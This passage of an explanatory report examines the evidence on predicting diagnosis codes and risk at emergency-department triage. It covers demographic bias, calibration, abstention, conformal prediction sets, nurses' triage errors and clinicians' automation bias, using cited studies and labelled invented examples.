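Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harmful switches when they added race, language or insurance status, but a larger experiment on recommendations found effects. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same medical details, one without a label and 31 with different social or demographic labels. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

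The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as physicians judged necessary. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income.

The two results are compatible. Omar and colleagues asked models for recommendations and compared them with physicians' judgement, while Jarrett and colleagues asked models which of two patients was more urgent and checked the answers against outcomes. A label could change which tests a model suggests without much changing how it ranks patients. The studies also used different models, and Jarrett's team found that the effects varied greatly between models. Predicting codes isn't exactly like either task, so a hospital would have to test its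 own predictor.

The usual way to test whether a model treats men and women differently is to change only the recorded sex and compare the outputs. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) applies this general approach to emergency triage. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race together and found that language models' triage decisions differed by sex, most of all within certain racial groups. *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit of three consumer symptom checkers, Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI. In that audit, written cases that differed only in the patient's sex, including cases of reduced blood flow to the heart, received different urgency levels and differently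 ordered diagnoses.

Such a difference is not necessarily an error, because sex changes the probability of many diseases. A tool that ignored sex would do badly with ectopic pregnancy, for example. The symptom-checker audit used written cases with no outcomes, so it can reveal a difference but can't show which answer was better.

Leaving sex out of the model doesn't prevent unequal error rates between men and women. The 2023 model receives neither age nor sex, but if women having heart attacks reported chest pain less often than men, it would still miss heart attacks more often in women. Checking for this still requires the recorded sex of the test patients.

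Prediction software could also reduce inequality. Romero Milà, Coggan and Fine (2026) found that disparities in nurses' triage scores were smaller or absent among patients whom both the nurses and an algorithm rated high-risk. They project from past records that supporting nurses with algorithmic scores could reduce disparities with little effect on patient flow. However, their projection concerns acuity levels, which, unlike diagnosis codes, don't depend on a coder.

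### Oxygen readings and missing words

Some errors are already in the data the model receives. A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, and it can read too high in patients with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. These were inpatients receiving extra oxygen, and the study used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour, so the figures at triage could differ.

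An oximeter error can affect two of a code predictor's inputs, the saturation reading and the triage level. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has a true saturation of 87% but the oximeter shows 93%. That reading is above the ESI's 92% cutoff, so the nurse may leave the patient at level 3. The model then receives both the reading and the level, and both suggest a milder illness. More training data from the same devices wouldn't correct this, because the model has no information about skin colour with which to identify the readings that are too high.

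A language barrier affects the complaint, which supplied most of the 2023 model's accuracy. A man who speaks little English might have pain that began suddenly in his chest, felt like tearing and moved to his back. Without an interpreter, the nurse might understand only that his back hurts and type "back pain". The record would then lack the description of his pain, the one classic feature of aortic dissection it could have contained, and the model would probably predict M54, the category for back pain.

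Staff may learn the rest from a relative an hour later, but a model that runs only once, at triage, will not use it. Rerunning the model might not be enough if it is a language model, since Srirag and colleagues found that such models largely kept the urgency level they had chosen from the opening complaint. Jarrett and colleagues found that language made no consistent difference, but they added the patient's language to a record that was otherwise complete. Their finding offers little reassurance here because this patient's record is missing important words.

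## Can the model show when it does not know?

A code predictor gives an answer for every patient, including a man whose torn aorta was recorded at triage as "back pain". Staff can judge how far to trust an answer only from the probability attached to it. If the probabilities are reliable, the software can withhold predictions that are probably wrong, or list more diagnoses when no single one stands out.

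### Calibration for the top answer and for each code

Write *ŷ* for the model's top code, *p̂* for the probability it gives that code, and *Y* for the code that the coder later records. The top answer is calibrated if, for every probability *q*,

*P*(*Y* = *ŷ* | *p̂* = *q*) = *q*

The model gave Ruth's top code, R07, a probability of 0.46. Among all patients whose top code has a probability of 0.46, whatever the code is, 46% should turn out to have that code.

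A stricter version applies to each code *k* on the list, whether or not it ranks first. Write *p*ₖ for the probability that the model gives to code *k*:

*P*(*Y* = *k* | *p*ₖ = *q*) = *q*

Ruth's 5% probability of heart attack (I21) is calibrated in this sense if 5% of the patients given that probability later receive the code. Alerts for dangerous diagnoses need this kind of calibration because such a diagnosis is seldom the most likely one.

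Few visits have exactly the same probability, so researchers sort them into groups, usually ten, and compare each group's average probability with the share of correct answers. This table covers 1,000 invented visits.

| Probability of top code | Visits | Average probability | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 10 | 8% | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| 10–20% | 60 | 16% | 12 | 20% | 4 |
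| 20–30% | 120 | 25% | 30 | 25% | 0 |
| 30–40% | 150 | 35% | 54 | 36% | 1 |
| 40–50% | 160 | 45% | 64 | 40% | 5 |
| 50–60% | 140 | 55% | 70 | 50% | 5 |
| 60–70% | 120 | 65% | 72 | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 67 | 67% | 8 |
| 80–90% | 80 | 85% | 60 | 75% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 51 | 85% | 10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of visits in each group:

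ECE = Σ (visits in group / all visits) × |share correct − average probability|

In this example, the expected calibration error is (10 × 2 + 60 × 4 + … + 60 × 10) / 1,000, or 4.7 percentage points, which papers write as 0.047. The model is overconfident in the group of predictions where its confidence is highest. That group adds only 0.6 points to the total because it is small, but staff would be most inclined to act on those predictions.

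A hospital can correct a model's overconfidence without retraining it. The hospital measures the overconfidence on a separate set of visits and adjusts the model's probabilities to match, for example from 95% to 85%. The probabilities then better reflect how often the model is right, but the model does not get better at distinguishing between patients.

A low ECE is also easy to get with a useless model. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on 135 decision points from 62 public cases, where each model had to choose between asking for more information and recommending self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. They also tested a baseline that ignored the patient and always used the frequencies of the four answers in earlier cases as its probabilities. Its top answer was always a routine appointment, with a probability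 of 36%, and was right about that often, so its ECE was 0.009. The lowest ECE among the five AI models was 0.133.

The Brier score shows the baseline's weakness more clearly. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so it reflects how well a model separates patients as well as how well it is calibrated. Lower scores are better. The baseline scored 0.730, and a model called Jev scored 0.610, although Jev's ECE was 0.226.

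### When a good average hides a bad code

Suppose a model gives 200 of 10,000 patients a 1% probability of heart attack, and ten of the 200 are having one. The true risk in this group is 5%, 4 points higher than predicted. But the group is only 2% of all visits, so the gap adds 0.08 points to the ECE for I21, which would still look excellent. The ECE for top answers would not change, because I21 is not the top code for any patient. Yet under the cost rule with a 2% threshold, none of the ten patients would trigger an alert.

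A more informative check compares predicted and actual counts among the patients with the highest probabilities for a code. In that group, the model predicted two heart attacks and ten occurred. This check is reliable only with enough cases, which are hard to get for rare diseases.

The same masking occurs in real medical data. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) tested two models that answered set questions about the reports. Their ECEs were 0.022 and 0.026 when pooled over all the questions, but one model had an ECE of 0.370 on whether the cancer had invaded bone. It gave its answers to that question an average probability of 84.5% and was right 50.3% of the time. The pooled ECE of a code predictor with 50 categories could hide a similar failure at least as easily.

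### Withholding uncertain predictions

The simplest way to use the probabilities is abstention. The software shows a prediction only if the top probability reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise shows nothing. Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the share of patients who get an answer. For the 1,000 invented visits, the trade looks like this:

| Threshold | Patients answered | Wrong among those answered |
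|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 15% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one gives an error–coverage curve, which shows whether abstention helps. If the probabilities were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at 52% at every level of coverage. The 2023 model's published precision and recall probably give one point on the curve, where the model answers for about 68% of patients and 26% of those answers are wrong.

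The curve can be much better when the input contains the answer. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev answered 877 of 1,273 exam questions with a probability of at least 0.90, and only 15 of those answers were wrong. Exam questions are written to give a well-informed reader enough information to answer them. Many triage records don't contain enough information to determine the diagnosis, so no threshold would give a code predictor a curve like that.

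A model that abstains when unsure also gives the most answers for the patients who need it least. It would readily code burns, which the nurse recognises too, but would probably abstain more often for vague complaints such as weakness. Staff can see when the model abstains, but they would get no warning of a confident error, such as a torn aorta coded as R07 (throat and chest pain) with a score above the threshold.

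### Tests on triage decisions

The most relevant recent tests of abstention concern urgency, not diagnosis codes. They use decision models, a new kind of language model that takes a description and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text (Delaunay, 2026, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*). A code predictor's output has the same form. Delaunay also found that the software's separate "confidence" value is only a rescaling of the top probability, so it adds no information.

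*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) evaluated 16 of these models on 233 synthetic and 10,000 real cases of the kind symptom-checking apps handle. The best models gave the right triage category for 72.1% of the synthetic cases. On the real cases, they agreed with an existing triage algorithm 56.1% of the time, which does not measure whether the patients turned out to be seriously ill.

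The models did better at a narrower task, spotting emergencies early in the questioning. The best one reached an AUC of 0.87 using only the user's complaint, risk factors, answers about warning signs, and basic details such as age. With an error margin of 5%, it could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of users. The rest would continue with the full set of questions. Bontrup concludes that decision models should not replace triage software but could shorten the questioning.

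If the margin means that 5% of the decisions may be wrong, about 25 of the roughly 500 early decisions per 1,000 users would be wrong. The safety of the rule depends heavily on how many of those 25 are missed emergencies. In a population where fewer than 5% of users have an emergency, software could answer "no emergency" for every user and stay within the margin. A hospital adopting such a rule would need separate limits for missed emergencies and false alarms.

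A model can also fail to detect that a description is incomplete. In You and colleagues' test, the right answer at 37 of the 135 decision points was to ask for more information. Jev chose it three times, and the best of the five models chose it ten times. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether it had enough information to recommend care, it identified 36 of the 37 points where information was missing, but it also asked for more at 54 of the other 98.

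Adjusting the cutoff for the separate question gave a better balance. The researchers chose a cutoff that kept false alarms to at most 10% on one set of cases. On the test cases, it found 26 of the 37 points and raised a false alarm at 15 of the 98, or 15%. A cutoff chosen on one set of patients may therefore exceed its false alarm limit on another.

### Lists built to contain the right code

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a cutoff with a guarantee. It produces a prediction set, a list of codes built to contain the recorded one at a chosen rate, and works with any model that gives probabilities. For example, a hospital might want lists that contain the recorded code for 80% of patients.

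1. The hospital sets aside some visits that played no part in training. Here there are nine.
2. For each visit, it takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded code. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. In order, the nine scores are 0.10, 0.18, 0.29, 0.36, 0.45, 0.54, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97.
3. It adds 1 to the number of visits and multiplies by the chosen rate, rounding up if necessary. (9 + 1) × 0.80 is 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, 0.88.
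4. A new patient's list contains every code with a score of 0.88 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.12.

Ruth's list would be R07, at 0.46, and R06 (abnormal breathing), at 0.14. Heart attack, at 0.05, would be left off.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. Ruth's recorded code will have a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If she is the same sort of patient as the other nine, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. It has an 8/10 chance of falling in the first eight places, in which case her list contains that code. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model needs longer lists to reach 80%.

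With a 90% target, the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.97, so the list includes every code with a probability of at least 0.03. Ruth's list would then include heart attack and perhaps as many as eleven other codes. A 95% target requires at least 19 visits. With only nine, the cutoff would be the tenth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the list would have to contain all 50 codes. A hospital would use far more than 19 visits, because the 80% is an average over possible calibration samples. The real rate could easily be ten points off with nine visits, but would usually be within two or three points with 1,000.

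### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each disease. Suppose lists designed to contain the recorded code for 90% of visits are tested on 1,000 visits, 20 of them with dangerous diagnoses. If the lists contain the code for 890 of the other 980 visits and 10 of the 20 dangerous ones, they reach 90% overall but miss half of the dangerous diagnoses. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. Lists that contain the code for 740 of 800 English speakers (92.5%) and 160 of 200 other patients (80%) also average 90%.

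The 90% guarantee also doesn't hold for patients who differ from those in the calibration visits. A cutoff set in July may fail in January, when influenza changes the mix of illnesses, and a cutoff set in Boston has no guarantee in another city. If the hospital removed visits with codes outside the model's list before calibrating, the guarantee doesn't cover those patients. It also applies only to the recorded code, which for Martin was R07, even though he had a heart attack.

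A separate cutoff for each code, calculated only from visits with that code, extends the guarantee to each disease, but rare diseases require data from many visits. A 95% rate for heart attack needs at least 19 recorded cases, or about 8,000 visits at the national rate. Aortic dissection, which occurs in one in 12,200 visits, would need about 230,000. The lists would also get longer. If the model gave many heart attack patients probabilities as low as 2% for heart attack (I21), the cutoff for that code would have to be about that low, and most patients with chest pain would have heart attack on their lists.

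### When a list is too long to use

Lists of possible diagnoses are likely to be long at triage. In the Boston study of admitted patients, o1 named up to five diagnoses from the triage record and included the right one 67% of the time, so its lists would need to be longer to reach 90%.

For a woman of 80 whose complaint is recorded as "weakness", a list that reflects the model's uncertainty might hold fifteen diagnoses, including anaemia, a urinary infection, dehydration, pneumonia, stroke and a heart attack. Such lists would include the right code at the stated rate, but the nurse already knew that weakness in an old patient could be any of these. The list doesn't help the nurse decide whether the patient can wait, and working through it would take time from other patients.

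A long list of diagnoses can still be useful if they all call for the same next step. For a man who fell on his outstretched hand, the list might contain six kinds of fracture and sprain, all of which lead to a radiograph. A hospital could therefore group codes by action before building the lists. The man's list would shrink to one entry, but the woman's would still include "electrocardiogram now", "brain scan now" and "routine blood tests". The length of her list could be a reason not to send her to an area for minor complaints. But if the model's output shows only that she needs a full assessment, it adds little diagnostic information, and a simpler prediction could serve her better.

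### Predicting deterioration instead

Triage data may be better suited to predicting whether a patient will become critically ill than to naming the disease. In the fairest comparison, Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues used the same patients and inputs for both tasks. With routine data from the first 90 minutes, the average AUC was 0.747 for diagnosis codes and 0.837 for 15 kinds of deterioration, such as cardiac arrest, intensive care and death. Adding the raw electrocardiogram raised these to 0.826 and 0.912. The averages cover very different numbers of targets, and the inputs include blood tests that aren't available at triage, so the comparison supports the idea but doesn't prove it for triage data.

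Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, used triage data from 135,470 adult visits in a national US survey to predict admission to intensive care or death in hospital. Their best model had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the ESI level alone.

One such target pools patients with many diseases. The data contained 2,782 critical visits, but only 138 were for stroke and 64 for heart attack. A model trained and calibrated on all the critical visits has far more cases to learn from than a model of any one disease.

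In the test set, 823 of 40,641 visits had a critical outcome. Treating ESI levels 1 and 2 as high-risk flagged 5,814 patients and found 409 of the 823. The neural network flagged 10,298 and found 657. It flagged about 18 more patients for each additional critical outcome it found, and only 6% of its flags were correct. The study dropped 67,674 visits with missing information, about a third of the original total. It also took patients' other illnesses, which were among the inputs, from diagnosis codes that a triage nurse would have only if they dated from an earlier visit.

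The field has not moved far beyond that AUC. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of critical illness in adults and found an AUC of 0.874, with 0.803 to 0.922 expected in a new setting. They found that prediction studies often reported calibration poorly and lacked external validation, so the predicted probabilities behind these AUCs remain largely unchecked.

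Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report calibration in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*. They used records from 1,842 adults at a hospital in Luzhou, China, and included only information that staff had recorded by the end of triage. The models predicted whether a patient would have a critical event in the next 72 hours: intensive care, a breathing tube or ventilator, resuscitation, emergency treatment such as drugs to raise blood pressure, or death. Two machine-learning models had AUCs of about 0.83, and ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.82.

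The researchers checked calibration using the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. A slope below 1 means that the high risks are too high and the low ones too low. In 553 patients held back from training, the slope was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 1.29. This is reassuring, but the estimate is imprecise because only 64 of those patients had a critical event. The researchers had looked at this group in an earlier analysis, so they don't treat it as an independent test.

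At the chosen risk threshold of 10.6%, the model flagged 147 of the 553 patients. Of these alerts, 105 were false, and the model missed 22 of the 64 critical events. Removing the nurse's triage level from the inputs lowered the AUC only from 0.828 to 0.817, so a hospital could run a model like this before the nurse chooses a level.

The choice of patients makes the alerts look more accurate than they would probably be at triage. The study included only patients who later entered observation or hospital care (2,518 of 61,384 adult visits, before further exclusions), and nobody can know at triage which patients will. The rate of critical events was 11.6% in the study, compared with 2.1% in Raita and colleagues' national sample. If the model caught the same share of critical events and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients, about 6% of its alerts would be correct at the national rate,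 instead of 29%. It might wrongly flag a smaller share of the healthier patients it has not yet been tested on, but confirming that would require a test on everyone who comes through triage.

Deterioration as an outcome also leaves out some patients a code predictor should help. A stroke patient who goes to an ordinary ward and never regains the use of an arm has no critical event under Wu and colleagues' definition. Neither does Martin, unless his heart attack puts him in intensive care or leads to another listed event within three days. A low predicted risk of deterioration would be correct for both patients, but they would still need urgent treatment.

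## How could a wrong prediction change a patient's care?

A wrong code affects a patient only if someone acts on it. If a hospital uses predictions only as daily totals, the worst result is a badly planned shift. Once staff see a predicted code beside a patient's name, it can change how long the patient waits, which part of the department treats them, which tests come first and which disease the physician considers first. Srirag and colleagues found no such model in clinical use, so the evidence on these four effects comes from nurses' own triage errors, experiments with other AI advice, and a tool that predicts risk.

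### How often is the triage level already wrong?

A predictor would be added to a triage process that already goes wrong often. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020. There were too many charts to review by hand, so the team wrote rules that compare the nurse's ESI level with the care that followed. For example, level 3 was too low a priority if the patient went on to need a ventilator or a critical drug, and too high if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians who reviewed 200 charts without seeing the rules' results agreed with the rules 96% of the time.

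By these rules, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They overtriaged 28.9% and undertriaged 3.3%, but the undertriage rate is an average that includes millions of visits in which nothing serious was wrong. Among patients who needed critical treatment, nurses gave 65.9% a level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but were given level 4.

The rules use information from later in the visit, so they probably overstate how often a nurse could have done better. For example, a suicidal patient belongs at level 2 under the handbook, but the rules count that patient as overtriaged if the visit involved fewer than two kinds of resource. The data also come from one health system that used version 4 of the index, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023. Still, any new tool should be compared with the nurses' record, which leaves plenty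 of room for improvement.

A triage level that is too low delays care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rules to 5,929 patients at these departments who had an aortic dissection, bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage) or a STEMI, a type of heart attack that shows on an electrocardiogram. Nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. The table gives typical minutes from arrival, adjusted for differences between patients.

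| Condition | Event | Correct level | Level too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Brain scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Aortic dissection | Chest scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Aortic dissection | Beta-blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Aortic dissection | Patient leaves the department | 295 | 359 |
| STEMI | Electrocardiogram ordered | under 5 | under 5 |

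(The paper's opening summary swaps the two drug delays. These figures follow its detailed results.)

A nine-minute delay in ordering a scan matters less than an extra hour before a patient with a dissection leaves the emergency department for surgery or a ward. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that a tear in the part of the aorta nearest the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients per hour after symptoms begin. The measured delays are probably underestimates, because the researchers could include only patients whose dissection the emergency department recognised, so patients sent home with a diagnosis of back pain, for example, were left out.

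### Place in the queue

A model that needs the acuity level as an input could still do harm if software used its predictions to sort patients within each level. For example, the nurse might assign level 3 to the man whose torn aorta was recorded as "back pain", which led the model to predict M54. He would then wait behind people with fever and abdominal pain, and his scan, drugs and surgery would all start later, as they did for the undertriaged patients in the table.

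Staff could catch the error while he waits. A nurse who checks him again after an hour might find that the pain has moved or that his blood pressure has dropped. But a nurse with a full waiting room has to choose whom to recheck, and a code for back pain would make him a low priority for that too.

### The part of the department

A patient's triage category also affects what kind of room they get and whether they see a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*. Departments commonly send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast track, an area where staff treat minor problems quickly, often without a bed.

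Suppose a 67-year-old woman arrives dizzy because of a stroke. The model predicts R42 (dizziness) from the word "dizzy", and the nurse relies on that code and sends her to the fast track. The clinician there has the first good chance to catch the mistake, perhaps by asking her to walk across the room. If she staggers, she moves to the main department, but she has lost part of the few hours in which clot-dissolving drugs can help. If the clinician is busy and wrongly assumes from her placement that somebody has ruled out anything serious, she may go home with an untreated stroke.

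### The first tests

Predictions could also prompt tests before a physician is free. A man having a heart attack might complain of heartburn, and the model might predict K21, acid reflux. If the hospital uses predictions only to add tests, he is no worse off than today. If it uses them to decide who can skip an electrocardiogram, he may not get the test that would have shown the heart attack.

A fixed rule can protect patients from a wrong label, as it did for STEMI patients in the 2025 study. All 21 departments had a protocol for triage nurses to get an electrocardiogram done quickly. Nurses wrongly gave level 3 to 731 of the STEMI patients (16.1%), but the typical wait for an electrocardiogram order was under five minutes whether or not the level was right. A wrong predicted code would do as little harm, provided the hospital never let a prediction cancel the protocol.

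This protection doesn't cover everyone. Martin's electrocardiogram looked normal during his heart attack. No test for dissections or bleeding around the brain is quick and cheap enough to give to everyone with suspicious symptoms, and those are the conditions for which undertriaged patients waited longer.

### The first idea in the physician's mind

A predicted code could also influence a physician who reads it before meeting the patient. The closest natural experiment comes from *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), which examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. In 4.1% of the visits, the triage nurse's "patient visit reason"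 mentioned heart failure.

Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the entry added little medical information and mainly changed what the physician read first. The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for age, heart rate, low oxygen, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, and signs of how severe the heart failure was.

| Adjusted result | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
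|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Minutes from arrival to that test | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| Physician ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly when a clot was unlikely, those patients should have had fewer clots than other patients over the next 30 days. They had about as many, so physicians seem to have tested them less for some reason other than lower risk. Ly and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first piece of information.

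This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because nurses did not mention heart failure at random. The patients whose heart failure they mentioned had been in hospital for it more often. Some may have told both nurse and physician that their heart failure was acting up again, which would have influenced the physician even without a written entry. The difference in clots diagnosed on the day also rests on very few patients, because 4.1% of the visits is about 4,400, and 0.08% of those is three or four people. The difference in testing is firmer, at roughly 200 fewer patients tested than expected. Whether the delay harmed anyone is unknown.

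A code predictor could put a label like this on almost every record instead of one in 25. Suppose a woman with chronic heart failure has a new clot in her lung, and the model predicts I50, the category for heart failure. Her physician orders a BNP test. The result is high, as it often is in patients like her, so the physician starts treatment for heart failure. The next chance to catch the error comes when she doesn't improve. If nobody scans her lungs, the coder will list I50, and the model's wrong prediction will be scored as correct.

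The comparison is imperfect because the nurses' entries were true (the patients did have heart failure), while a predicted code may be false. Physicians might also trust software more or less than a colleague's note. Ly and colleagues suggest showing physicians the patient's general signs and symptoms rather than specific diagnoses. For a code predictor, that would mean showing R06 (abnormal breathing) and hiding I50 (heart failure), which would remove most of the reason for having a predictor.

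### Do clinicians notice wrong advice?

Each of these routes has a point where a clinician could overrule the model. Controlled experiments show that clinicians often don't.

Jabbour and colleagues ran an early study in 13 US states in 2022 and 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a systematically biased model.

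Explanations made the bias visible but did not undo the harm from biased predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which is unrelated to why a patient can't breathe.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The 30% error rate in those 40 suggestions is similar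 to that of the 2023 code predictor, which was probably wrong in about a quarter of the answers it gave.

Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

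In the trial, physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only three cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing the help of correct advice, rather than from being misled.

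### When does advice help more than it harms?

Advice can also correct physicians' mistakes, and several trials have found a net benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials:

- In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In 2025, the same group found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.
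- In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

The effect of a model's advice also depends on the physician's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the output was biased.

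*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for weighing benefit against harm. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 written questions, then could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

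Most of the harm occurred when CORA gave a wrong answer with a convincing citation. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. They had all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, so asking physicians to write down their own diagnosis first would not prevent this kind of error.

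The same study allows a rough estimate of how accurate a tool must be to do more good than harm. Physicians adopted CORA's right answer 64% of the time when their own was wrong, and gave up their own right answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong. The estimate assumes that physicians alone are right in 700 of 1,000 cases and that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

| Accuracy of the tool | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
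|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 300 × 0.88 × 0.64 = 169 | 700 × 0.12 × 0.35 = 29 | +140 |
| 74% | 300 × 0.74 × 0.64 = 142 | 700 × 0.26 × 0.35 = 64 | +78 |
| 50% | 300 × 0.50 × 0.64 = 96 | 700 × 0.50 × 0.35 = 123 | −27 |

CORA was right for about 88% of the physicians' decisions. The actual net gain was 118 per 1,000, so the calculation somewhat overestimates the benefit. The other two rows use the 2023 code predictor's results. Showing physicians a code that is right about half the time for every patient would leave them slightly worse off, but showing it only when the model is fairly confident would help.

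The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because physicians would probably learn to discount a tool that is wrong half the time, and would then ignore some of its correct answers. Dermatology questions also differ from emergency care. By the end of a visit, an emergency physician has test results that the model never had, and should be right more than 70% of the time. The model would therefore have fewer errors to correct and more chances to lead the physician away from a correct diagnosis.

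### A triage tool in three departments

None of these experiments involved real patients in a busy department. The best evidence from that setting concerns TriageGO, which predicts risk rather than diagnoses. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool uses a patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, complaint and current medical problems to estimate the probability of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. If either of the first two probabilities passes a threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

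Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the main results in *NEJM AI* in 2025, comparing the 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at three emergency departments in one US health system. The share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. If 2.1% of visits had critical outcomes, as in Raita and colleagues' national sample, nurses would identify about nine more of the 210 such patients in 10,000 visits than before.

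Levin and colleagues report 174,648 visits, 83,404 before and 91,244 after. Their economic analysis uses 170,723 because it leaves out 3,925 patients who left before staff had decided whether to admit them.

The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, while the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from rating more people urgent. Since more patients went to the fast track, a safety check would need to measure how many of them turned out to be seriously ill.

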